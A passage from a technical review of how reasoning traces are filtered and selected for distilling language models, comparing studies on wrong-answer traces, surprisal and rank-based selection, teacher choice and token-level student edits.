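|---|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
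| Majority vote | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Model judge | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| fastText classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 answers | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest 8 of 16 answers | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| English only | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| Contains marked Python code | – | 41.7 | – |

The fastText classifier, a small, fast text model trained to tell strong reasoning models' answers from GPT-4o-mini's, was the best filter for code, but it beat using all the data by only 0.1 points. The standard errors are about 0.3 to 0.5 points and include variation from repeated testing but not from repeated training, so differences of a point mean little. Guha and colleagues concluded that no filter justified the loss of data and dropped the filtering step.

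Filtering looks slightly better when compared with a random half. For code, almost every filter beat the random half, the classifier by 2.5 points, but none did for mathematics. The two filters that aim at correctness, the vote and the judge, did worse than the random half on mathematics and science data. Neither had a reference answer, so these results are better evidence about filtering by estimated correctness than about filtering by actual correctness.

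An earlier OpenThoughts data set gives a better test, because its builders had verified the mathematics and code by matching answers and running unit tests. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.9 after training on the verified data and 45.0 after training on an unverified version. A 32-billion-parameter student averaged 64.5 with the verified data and 62.1 with the unverified version. One pair of runs at each size isn't enough to show that larger students need cleaner data, but the results for small students may not hold for larger ones.

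Drawing more answers per question can replace the examples a filter removes. With the total held at 31,600 examples, going from one answer per question to 16 raised the average score from 39.8 to 41.3 for code and from 35.0 to 36.2 for science, but lowered it from 41.7 to 40.1 for mathematics. So repeated sampling did little for quality at a fixed size. It is useful because it yields up to 16 times as many examples from the same questions, and scores kept rising as the data sets grew.

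The choice of teacher made a clearer difference. Students trained on code traces from QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, averaged 44.2, while those trained on code traces from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 42.3. With mathematics traces, the averages were 44.2 and 41.6. Yet R1 itself scores higher than QwQ-32B on several tests, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. An appendix to the same study lists lower averages for R1's students, 38.0 for code and 40.6 for mathematics, so the size of QwQ-32B's advantage is uncertain, although its students lead in both versions.

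Choosing questions mattered more than filtering answers. Selecting the mathematics questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest responses led to an average score of 41.9, compared with 35.2 for random questions. The final data set has 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B, with no answer filter. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on it averaged 55.3 over twelve tests. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, trained on R1's filtered traces, averaged 42.9, though the two data sets differ in many other ways.

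### Students trained on wrong answers

A more direct way to test the filter is to train one student on traces with correct answers and another on traces with wrong ones. Li, Cao and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (February 2025). They had QwQ-32B-Preview solve hard mathematics problems, then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces with correct answers and another on about as many with wrong answers. The model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3% after training on the correct answers and to 63.1% after training on the wrong ones.

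That 3.2-point gap may be partly chance. In the same series of experiments, the average was 62.3% after removing a fifth of the sentences with words like "wait", and 65.9% after removing half of them. If the averages can move by three points in the wrong direction, the gap is weak evidence either way.

Yang and colleagues used a stricter design. Their two training sets had the same 19,000 questions, each with one of R1's traces, and differed only in whether the answers were right. Training on the correct set gave clearly better results. They also found that training on correct traces doesn't always help. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces, scored 7.5 points lower on AIME 2024 after further training on only its own correct traces.

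*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used smaller students and included human-written solutions in the comparison. Gemma-2-27B-IT attempted each problem 64 times, and where this produced both correct and wrong traces, the team picked one of each at random. In Countdown, one of the tasks, the model must reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers, using each once.

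*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained five student models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on balanced sets of correct or wrong mathematics traces written by Qwen3-8B. It also tested the students outside mathematics.

| Study | Student | Test | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Four mathematics tests | 66.3 | 63.1 |
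| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2024 | 52.8 | 41.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | 39.4 | 34.0 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | MATH500 | 23 | 19 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K, school arithmetic | 38 | 40 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Countdown | 36 | 16 |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Four mathematics tests | 53.5 | 53.5 |
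| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Three general tests | 51.4 | 66.2 |

In most rows, students trained on correct traces score at least as high as those trained on wrong ones, with gaps of up to 20 points. Students still learn a lot from wrong traces. Even in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the student trained on wrong traces scored far higher than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the developer's own tuned version, which scored 10.0% on AIME 2024. The human-written solutions in *Shape of Thought* were all correct, yet Gemma-2-2B scored only 17% on MATH500 and 29% on GSM8K after training on them, lower than after training on either set of model-written traces. Chandra and colleagues report the best test score each student reached during training, which inflates the scores in every condition, and a two-point difference on 500 problems could be due to chance.

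The last row is surprising because the students trained on wrong mathematics traces led by 10 to 15 points on general tests at every size. The advantage was largest on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, at 13 to 21 points. Such a steady gap might partly come from how readably the students state their choice, which a final score can't separate from reasoning.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) is the most direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered data. Fan, Li and colleagues wanted to shorten a reasoning model's traces without making the model less accurate. They had the model write traces for 1,000 hard problems, then cut each trace to the shortest opening that let a related non-reasoning model reach the correct answer. They kept the whole trace if no opening was enough, and replaced it with a brief instruction to answer directly if the non-reasoning model needed no help. Fine-tuning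 on all 1,000 examples gave a score of 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% for the 421 examples with correct traces. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%.

Each of these tests has 30 problems, so the AIME gap is two problems and the HMMT gap is six. The model scored 73.3% on AIME before this training, so both data sets lowered its score, though they also made its traces much shorter. In the study's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT with what appears to be the same student. The method's HMMT score therefore differs between the two sets of results by about as much as the supposed effect of filtering. Unfiltered data may help, but these results are too noisy to establish that.

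### Why wrong traces can help

A trace with a wrong answer may consist mostly of valid steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers and found only minor problems in 6 of Gemma's and 7 of Qwen's. Among ten correct-answer traces from each, 4 of Gemma's and 2 of Qwen's were fundamentally flawed. So the reasoning in the two sets differs less than the split by answer implies. The samples are tiny, but a second experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers trained a student on teacher-written traces that were wrong throughout, it performed worse than before training.

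They also argue that model-written traces suit the student because they resemble what it would write. They measure this by the loss at the start of training, which was 0.86 for human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 for every model-written set. Paraphrasing the human solutions with Gemma-2-27B-IT raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH500 score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Fan and colleagues likewise got better results on AIME 2025 with the student's own traces than with DeepSeek-R1's (50.0% against 43.3%), though that test has only 30 problems.

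Model-written traces may beat human ones because they are closer to what the student would write itself. Correct and wrong traces from the same teacher start at almost the same loss (0.57 and 0.58), so closeness can't explain much of any difference in how well they train the student.

The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. Wrong answers come more often from hard questions, which a correctness filter tends to remove, as it did in the Indian exam data. The comparisons above fit this explanation. When Yang and colleagues used the same questions for both sets, training on correct traces scored 5 to 11 points higher. In *Shape of Thought*, wrong traces gave better results only on GSM8K, where the teacher had produced wrong answers for 594 problems. Chandra and colleagues compared those with 594 correct traces drawn at random from nearly 7,000, so the wrong set probably had harder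 questions.

Fan and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their own result, which is that filtering removed the long, exploratory traces. They report that trace lengths vary far more in the full set than in the correct-only subset, although the caption of the supporting chart describes a comparison with DeepSeek's traces instead. Guha and colleagues have stronger evidence that long traces matter. When they removed every trace longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000 examples, the student's average over four tests fell from 51.4 to 42.3. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it fell to 34.2.

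In both studies, though, the filtered set was also smaller, so some of the loss may come from having less data. Fan and colleagues describe training for ten passes in batches of eight, which gives 1,250 updates with 1,000 examples and about 530 with 421. A control trained on a random 421 of the 1,000 examples is missing. The closest comparison used a different student, which scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 with 500 examples and 52.5% with 1,000. In the OpenThoughts experiments, discarding a random half of the answers lowered scores by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Size alone could therefore explain part of the AIME gap in *Hint Tuning*, and chance could explain the rest.

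Some traces marked wrong may have correct answers. Tian and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the errors in their wrong mathematics traces, and it put 2,599 of 3,660 (71%) under "Evaluation System". If that label means what it suggests, the checker had mis-scored many correct answers. In a second experiment, they trained student models on wrong answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where Gemini gave only 23% of the traces that label. The benefit outside the training subject was much smaller than in the mathematics experiment, with results on mathematics tests ranging from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4.

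### How much error a student tolerates

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a trace's content from that of its structure, meaning the order in which ideas are tried, checked and revised. To test content, they replaced digits in the 4,618 correct traces with random ones. The student averaged 66.3% when trained on the intact traces, 64.5% with a fifth of the digits replaced, 64.2% with half replaced, 62.0% with 70% replaced and 2.7% with all of them replaced.

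A short calculation suggests why the collapse is so sudden. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, 30% because it wasn't replaced and 7% because the random replacement happened to match it. Each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time, so a student that learns these frequencies still ranks the right digit first. If every digit is replaced, all ten are equally likely and the training data contain no information about which one is right.

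For structure, they cut the traces into steps and then shuffled them, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other correct traces.

| Change to the traces | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced from other traces | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The untrained model scored 56.7%, so shuffling two-thirds of the steps removed almost all the benefit of training, and the other two changes made the model worse than no training. The inserted steps all came from correct traces, but they didn't follow from the steps before them. Students trained on shuffled traces usually opened with "Wait" or "Alternatively" before there was anything to reconsider. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. Their evidence comes from a strong student that could already do arithmetic and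 so had little need to learn it from the traces.

A filter can also target a trace's structure. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes removing the 10% of DeepSeek-R1's traces that switch most often between approaches. This raised the average score over five benchmarks by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and by 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the longest traces instead did not produce the same gain. The filter needs no reference answer, since a program can count the steps that contain words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively".

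Random digits are a mild kind of damage because they don't teach any particular mistake. Chandra and colleagues tested a harsher kind by having the teacher write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixing them with correct-answer traces in rising proportions. The student was Gemma-2-2B, which solves 12% of MATH500 problems before training, or 17% with four worked examples in the prompt.

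| Training set | MATH500 | Loss at start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary wrong-answer traces | 19% | 0.58 |
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

With a quarter of the traces flawed, the student lost 5 of the 11 points it had gained from training. Chandra and colleagues call this tolerance because the score still matches that from training on human solutions, but it is a substantial drop from clean data. With three-quarters flawed, the student scored the same as before training. Its loss at the start of training barely differed between these sets, so matching traces to the student's style does not protect against bad reasoning.

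The benefit of filtering also depends on the task. In Countdown, a single wrong operation makes the answer wrong, and all three student models scored roughly twice as high when trained on correct traces as on wrong ones (36% against 16%, 38% against 21%, and 34% against 18%). Checking answers is worth doing for tasks like this, especially as a program can verify a solution exactly.

The damage is usually milder in ordinary mathematics data than in these tests. About 22% of the attempts that Yang and colleagues collected had wrong answers, as did 36% of those in the Indian exam data. Most of these wrong traces contain a local slip rather than invented mathematics. Leaving them in should harm a student model much less than including the same share of completely flawed traces, and the harder questions retained this way may offset that harm.

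## Choosing traces that suit the student

Traces A and B of the pencil problem are both correct, so an answer filter keeps both, but they may not teach a student equally well. A student that can already compute 84 − 59 easily gains almost nothing from trace A. It may learn more from trace B, which subtracts 60 and adds 1 back, a method the student may be able to use but seldom does. A third correct solution, written in notation the student rarely saw in training, might be too unfamiliar to learn from.

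*LARK* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing among correct traces, divides earlier methods into those that rely on outside judgments, such as judgments from a verifier or a model judge, and those that use the student's own probabilities. Most recent work on matching traces to students takes the second approach.

### Average surprisal

The average surprisal of a trace with T tokens is

S = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

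where p is the student's probability before it trains on the trace. This is the SFT loss without a mask, divided by the number of tokens. Here it is for five tokens from trace B, with invented probabilities. The rank is the token's position when all possible next tokens are in order of probability.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking | 0.02 | 3.91 | 6 |
| away | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 |
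| 60 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2 |
| leaves | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

The surprisals of the five tokens add up to 7.06, so the average is 1.41. Two of the tokens account for 88% of the total. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal. Here the perplexity is 4.1, so the student is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

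The simplest selection rule is to keep the correct trace with the lowest perplexity under the student. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) does this after briefly training the student on a small set of verified traces. Without that training, the perplexity might mostly reflect the student's unfamiliarity with the format.

### Why the most familiar trace is not the best

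Low surprisal turns out to be a poor guide when used alone. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers with 4 to 671 billion parameters write traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They trained five base models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on each teacher's traces separately and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests. These are the results for six of the teachers with Qwen2.5-7B as the student:

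| Teacher | Student's score | Average surprisal | Rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 0.65 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 50.0 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| Nemotron-Super | 48.3 | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.6 | 0.55 | 3.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.7 | 1.36 | 3.83 |

The least familiar traces, from GPT-OSS-20B, produced the worst student, and the most familiar, from Magistral-Small, produced the second-worst. The best teacher's traces fell between these two in familiarity.

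The last column is the measure that Yang, Lai and colleagues propose:

RSR = Σ min(rank_t, 100) / Σ surprisal_t

Both sums run over the tokens of the trace, and a lower ratio is better. High surprisal means that the student would probably not have written the token, so it can learn something from it. A low rank number means that the token was still among the student's leading candidates. The ratio is lowest when surprisal is high and rank numbers are low. Rank has a limit of 100 because the student has failed to predict the token whether its rank is 5,000 or 50,000.

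The five tokens of "Taking away 60 leaves 24" have ranks that add up to 11 and surprisals that add up to 7.06, so the ratio is 1.6. For a familiar passage, suppose the student gives each of the five tokens in "84 − 59 = 25" a probability of 0.9. Every rank is 1 and the surprisals add up to only 0.53, so the ratio is 9.5. For an unfamiliar passage, suppose three tokens have a probability of 0.5 and rank 1, while two have a probability of 0.001 and rank 80. The ratio is then 163/15.9, or 10.3, so the familiar and unfamiliar passages both score badly.

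Dividing the sums also avoids a numerical problem. When the student is almost certain of a token, the token's surprisal is close to zero, so its ratio is very large. Averaging these per-token ratios gave values in the millions for real traces.

Yang, Lai and colleagues compared the measures using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the teachers in the same order. For the six teachers above, the correlation was 0.94 for the ratio and 0.26 for low surprisal. Over all 11 teachers and five students, it averaged 0.86 for the ratio, 0.59 for rank, 0.49 for surprisal, 0.33 for the proportion of traces with correct answers, and 0.23 for the teacher's own test score.

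The 0.86 correlation depends partly on the limit on ranks. With a limit of 50, or with no limit, the correlation fell to 0.70, not far above the 0.65 for a simple quality score built from word counts. With a limit of 500, it was 0.82. Each correlation is based on only 11 teachers.

A more practical test was to choose one trace per problem from 33 candidates, three from each teacher.

| Student | Random choice | Lowest surprisal | Lowest ratio | Best single teacher |
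|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

Choosing traces by the ratio gained 6 to 8 points over choosing them at random. It beat the best single teacher by at most 1.2 points, and did slightly worse for one student. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding poor teachers, which takes much less compute than generating 33 traces for every problem.

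### How much the teacher should depend on the student

A large or strong model is not always a good teacher. Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.6 after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but 34.2 after training on traces from Qwen3-8B. With the 14-billion-parameter student, R1 was within 0.3 points of the best teacher. Weak students seem to have more trouble learning from R1's traces than strong students do.

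The case for tailoring the teacher to each student is weaker than Yang, Lai and colleagues suggest. QwQ-32B, which also did best in the OpenThoughts comparison, was within 1.2 points of the best result for all five students, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher for all five. Qwen3-4B-Thinking brought Qwen3-14B to 76.8, 0.6 points below the best result, although Yang, Lai and colleagues describe it as an ineffective teacher for that student.

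They also tried using the ratio to choose a teacher, using 200 sample traces from each candidate. Students trained on traces from the teachers ranked first and second scored 48.3 on average, compared with 48.7 for the two teachers that were actually best. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking ranked first among the six candidates for every student. Always using that teacher would have worked equally well, so this experiment doesn't show that the ratio can match different teachers to different students.

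Teacher rankings also change between studies. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from each of six teachers. QwQ-32B was again the best teacher, with an average of 43.6, but Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus came second with 37.3. GPT-OSS-120B and the much newer Qwen3.6-27B both scored below 15. Traces were limited to 16,384 tokens, so teachers that reason for longer would have supplied unfinished examples, which may explain some of the low scores.

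Jin and colleagues choose a teacher by asking each candidate to explain some problems in its own words and measuring the student's loss on the first 100 tokens of each explanation. Teachers whose explanations had lower loss produced better students. Loss on the opening of the teachers' ordinary traces did not predict the results, partly because some teachers start solving at once instead of restating the problem. Jin and colleagues argue that a familiar way of describing the problem helps the student, while filtering the reasoning for familiarity removes the unusual steps that are most worth learning. That explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the study used only six teachers and one student.

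### When the harder traces teach more

GPT-OSS-120B did badly as a teacher in both of those studies but very well in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, which compares its traces with those of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Both teachers solved the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, and every trace compared had a correct answer. The scores are averages over five competition-style tests.

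| Student | DeepSeek-R1-0528 traces | GPT-OSS-120B traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The GPT-OSS traces were harder to fit. Training loss levelled off at about 0.6 for them and at 0.2 to 0.3 for the DeepSeek traces. Neither more training steps nor raising the students' output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens closed the gap in test scores.

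Most of the difference in loss comes from routine tokens. After training, about three-quarters of the tokens in the DeepSeek traces had a loss below 0.1. Words that steer the argument still had an average loss of 1.53 in the DeepSeek traces (e.g. "Perhaps") and 1.78 in the GPT-OSS traces (e.g. "Thus"). If all other tokens averaged 0.05, steering words would need to make up about 14% of the DeepSeek tokens and 32% of the GPT-OSS tokens to produce the overall losses of 0.25 and 0.6. A low average loss can therefore mean that a trace contains a lot of easy arithmetic, and it is a poor measure of how well the student has learned to direct its reasoning.

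GPT-OSS-120B is a poor teacher in one study and a good one in another, most likely because the studies used different amounts of data. Yang, Lai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples, and it scored 28.1 with DeepSeek-R1's traces and 15.2 with GPT-OSS-120B's. In the other study, with about 500,000 examples, the order reversed. A student may be unable to learn an unfamiliar style from a few thousand examples, but able to learn it from half a million and then benefit from the denser reasoning. The studies use different tests and settings, though, and an experiment that varied only the number of examples would be much better evidence. A ranking of teachers from a small pilot may mislead a builder who plans a large run.

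### Removing traces that branch too often

The two teachers also reason differently. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 label each step as proposing a new idea, deducing something from the current one, verifying or backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 22.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's. R1 followed one proposal directly with a second 53% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-8B learned this pattern from R1's traces, and on AIME problems it sometimes returned to ideas it had already abandoned.

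If many of R1's branches lead nowhere, deleting some steps should do little harm. The researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from each trace and retrained the students. Scores fell substantially with the GPT-OSS traces but barely changed with R1's, and even rose on some tests.

These findings led to the branching filter. One version compares the number of steps in R1's trace with the number in GPT-OSS-120B's trace for the same problem. The simpler version, which counts steps with words like "Perhaps", needs only R1's traces. This table gives the simpler version's average scores and the student's token limit per answer.

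| Training traces | Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| Without the most-branching 10% | 58.2 | 51.3 | 58.5 |
| Least-branching half | 59.6 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Most-branching half | 56.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Without the longest 20% | 54.5 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

The largest average gain is 3.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B with the higher token limit. The largest gain on AIME 2025 is 5.1 points, from 54.0% to 59.1%, for Qwen3-8B trained on the least-branching half. These are the best of many combinations, and typical gains are closer to 2 points. The comparison between halves is more convincing because they are the same size and the least-branching half did better in all three columns, by 2.4 to 5.3 points.

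Removing the longest 20% of traces lowered scores by 3 to 6.5 points, so length is not the problem. Those traces overlapped little with the ones that branched most. A long trace may be a sustained deduction on a hard problem, and filtering by length removes those deductions too.

Branching explains only part of the difference between the teachers. With the 32,000-token limit, the best filtered sets brought Qwen3-8B to 59.6 and Qwen2.5-7B to 51.3, each about 3 points below its score with the GPT-OSS traces. The filter is still attractive for a builder who already has R1's traces, since it takes almost no compute and keeps most of the data.

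### Smaller students and shorter traces

Very small students trained on long traces often fail to finish their own. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that repetition accounted for more than 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long DeepSeek traces. Students trained on shorter traces from Gemini repeated themselves less.

In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared short traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with long ones from QwQ-32B. On MATH-500, short traces worked better for Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and long traces were slightly better at 7 billion. They also measured the size of the gradient each kind of trace produced in the attention weights, using the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). In one set of these weights, long traces increased the norm by about 5% in the smallest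 student and 62% in the largest. The extra reasoning seems to produce stronger updates in larger students, though these updates aren't necessarily better.

Instead of mixing long and short traces, Lan and colleagues create teachers that are intermediate between the two. If Θ_I holds the weights of the instruction model and Θ_R those of the reasoning model, a blended teacher has the weights

Θ_λ = λΘ_I + (1 − λ)Θ_R

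with λ between 0 and 1. This works because both models come from the same base, so their weights correspond. As λ increases, the traces get shorter. Students with 3 billion parameters usually did best with a blended teacher, and not with either of the original models. The full method collects traces at five values of λ, discards those with wrong answers, and selects from the rest with a score that rewards surprisal but penalises tokens the student is unlikely to learn.

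### Choosing examples before generating them

All of these methods score complete traces, so the builder pays for every trace that the selection later discards. SFTProbe, the method in *From Weeks to Hours*, scores the opening of each trace and generates the rest only for the examples it selects:

1. For every question, the teacher writes the first 100 tokens of a trace. In most cases, these restate the problem.
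2. The program shifts the student's weights θ₀ along a random direction u and measures the loss on those 100 tokens. The difficulty score of question j is d_j = L_j(θ₀ + εu). The distance ε is the point where the average loss stops curving upwards, known as the inflection point.
3. The program splits the questions from each source into two clusters by difficulty and drops the easier cluster.
4. The teacher extends the remaining traces to 1,000 tokens.
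5. The student gets a brief LoRA adaptation, typically 200 steps on 800 examples. The program uses it only to find the few directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights most.
6. Along each direction, the program shifts the original weights to two points, one at the inflection point and one where the loss has risen half as far. It measures every trace's loss at all of these points. With rank 2, there are two directions and four losses, which together form the trace's signature.
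7. The program clusters the signatures and draws equally from each cluster, with more examples from the harder sources. The teacher then completes only those traces.

The shift in step 2 matters because the student's ordinary loss on these tokens hardly depends on difficulty. As the weights move away from their starting point, loss rises faster on hard problems than on easy ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

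The signatures substitute for gradients, which take a lot of compute to calculate for every trace. Two examples with similar gradients change the student in similar ways, so training on both is partly redundant. Suppose the losses of two examples differ by at most δ at the starting weights and again at a distance ε along some direction. The average slope of that difference is then at most 2δ/ε. Curvature c can make the slope near the start larger by up to εc/2. The sum 2δ/ε + εc/2 is smallest at ε = 2√(δ/c), where it equals 2√(δc). With δ = 0.01 and c = 4, the best distance is 0.1 and the bound is 0.4.

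This supports shifting the weights further in flatter directions, but it doesn't justify using the inflection point in particular, which is a practical choice. Replacing the inflection points with ordinary training checkpoints lowered the average score on ten medical tests by 0.7 points, so the choice has a modest effect.

Jin and colleagues say the method needs as little as 5% of each trace. In practice it uses fixed lengths, so the percentage depends on how long the trace is. 1,000 tokens is 5% of a 20,000-token trace but 22% of their example, a 4,517-token medical trace.

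With 5,000 mathematics examples, the resulting student matched OpenThinker-7B, an OpenThoughts model trained on 89,000 examples, and the process was 53 times faster. With 7,500 examples, it scored 2.5 points higher. Part of this result is due to the teacher, because the 5,000 traces came from QwQ-32B and the 89,000 from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is the better teacher in most comparisons. There was no control trained on a random 5,000 of QwQ-32B's traces, so it's unclear how much the selection contributed.

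The medical experiments isolate the effect of selection better, and the effects are smaller. When choosing 1,000 traces from an existing set of 23,000, SFTProbe beat the best rival method by 1.1 points with a Llama student and roughly tied with a Qwen one. When the method generated its own 1,000 medical examples, the student came within 0.6 points of one trained on the full set, closing 76% of the gap between random sampling and the full set. This implies a gain of about 2 points over random sampling, which is less impressive than the saving in generation.

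### Letting the student replace unlikely tokens

A very small student may have no suitable traces to select from. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) has the student help write the traces instead. The method was first called Reverse Speculative Decoding and later renamed Interleaved-Policy Distillation (IPD). Two unrelated methods have the same initials. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) samples tokens from a blend of the teacher's and student's probabilities, and *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) has the two models take turns proposing and checking.

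Kim and colleagues have the teacher propose each token. The token stays if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise the student samples a replacement, and the teacher continues from there. Suppose the teacher follows "7 × 12 = 84." with "Whence", which the student gives a probability of 0.2%. The student might write "So" instead, and the teacher then continues with "84 − 59 = 25". The two models attempt each problem up to 16 times, and the dataset builder keeps a trace with a correct answer.

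The first experiments used 1,000 hard questions, with Qwen3-0.6B as the student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher that could solve only 234 of them. Together the two models solved 180 of those. For each remaining question, the student trained on the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt. The scores are averages over four tests.

| Training data | Average score | Tokens below 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
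| None | 25.95 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 20.64 | 6.70% |
| The 7-billion-parameter teacher's traces | 20.34 | 2.98% |
| The student's own traces | 25.80 | 0.00% |
| Student proposes, teacher approves | 20.88 | 0.72% |
| Teacher proposes, 10% threshold | 26.41 | 0.06% |
| Teacher proposes, 1% threshold | 27.21 | 0.09% |
| Teacher proposes, 0.3% threshold | 24.45 | 2.02% |

Ordinary traces from either teacher made the student worse, but traces made with the 1% threshold improved it by 1.3 points, though the student had replaced only 0.64% of the tokens. The student's own traces contained no surprises and brought no gain, even when it had 203 attempts per problem to match the computation used. Fan and colleagues had found a student's own traces better than DeepSeek-R1's, and argue that a foreign style requires the student to change how it writes while also improving its reasoning. The results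 here are consistent with that, but also suggest that a student needs some outside help to improve beyond its starting level.

Some of the damage from ordinary traces comes from unfinished answers. After training on R1's traces, the student scored 12.9% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. With GPQA Diamond excluded, this student averaged 23.2, compared with 26.4 for the untrained student and 27.4 for the one trained with the 1% threshold. The order is the same as with the test included, but the loss from R1's traces is smaller. The version in which the teacher approves the student's tokens averaged 26.5, so it no longer looks harmful.

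The revised abstract, which appears on the DAIR.AI summary page *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, reports stronger results. Qwen3-0.6B's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 24.55 to 29.72, and neither filtering traces nor masking the loss matched the gains from changing the text during generation.

There is good reason to expect this. With a loss mask, the student still trains on everything that follows "Whence". Filtering removes the whole trace, including the parts that suited the student. With a replacement, the teacher writes the rest of the trace from text the student might have written itself.

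The threshold removes only extreme cases, so the method conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that surprising tokens carry the most information. A probability threshold of 1% corresponds to a loss of 4.6. Before training, the steering words in the GPT-OSS and DeepSeek traces had average losses of 4.1 and 3.5, so many of them would pass. Raising the threshold to 10% would exclude most of them, and it gave Qwen3-0.6B a smaller gain. Kim and colleagues note that the tokens their student rejected were often connectives where the argument could go several ways. Learning from such tokens may help a student with 8 billion parameters but hinder one with 0.6 billion.

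Tailored traces have to be generated separately for each student, because those that Kim and colleagues wrote with Qwen3-0.6B did not help any of the other students they tried, including larger Qwen3 models. The teacher and student also need compatible vocabularies. Qwen3-1.7B improved clearly when trained on traces tailored to it, but Llama-3.2-1B hardly did. Llama's natural traces are about a quarter as long, and a method that keeps traces close to the student's usual output can't easily teach it to reason at greater length. Three successive rounds of generating traces and training on them, each starting from the newly trained student, made Qwen3-0.6B considerably worse.

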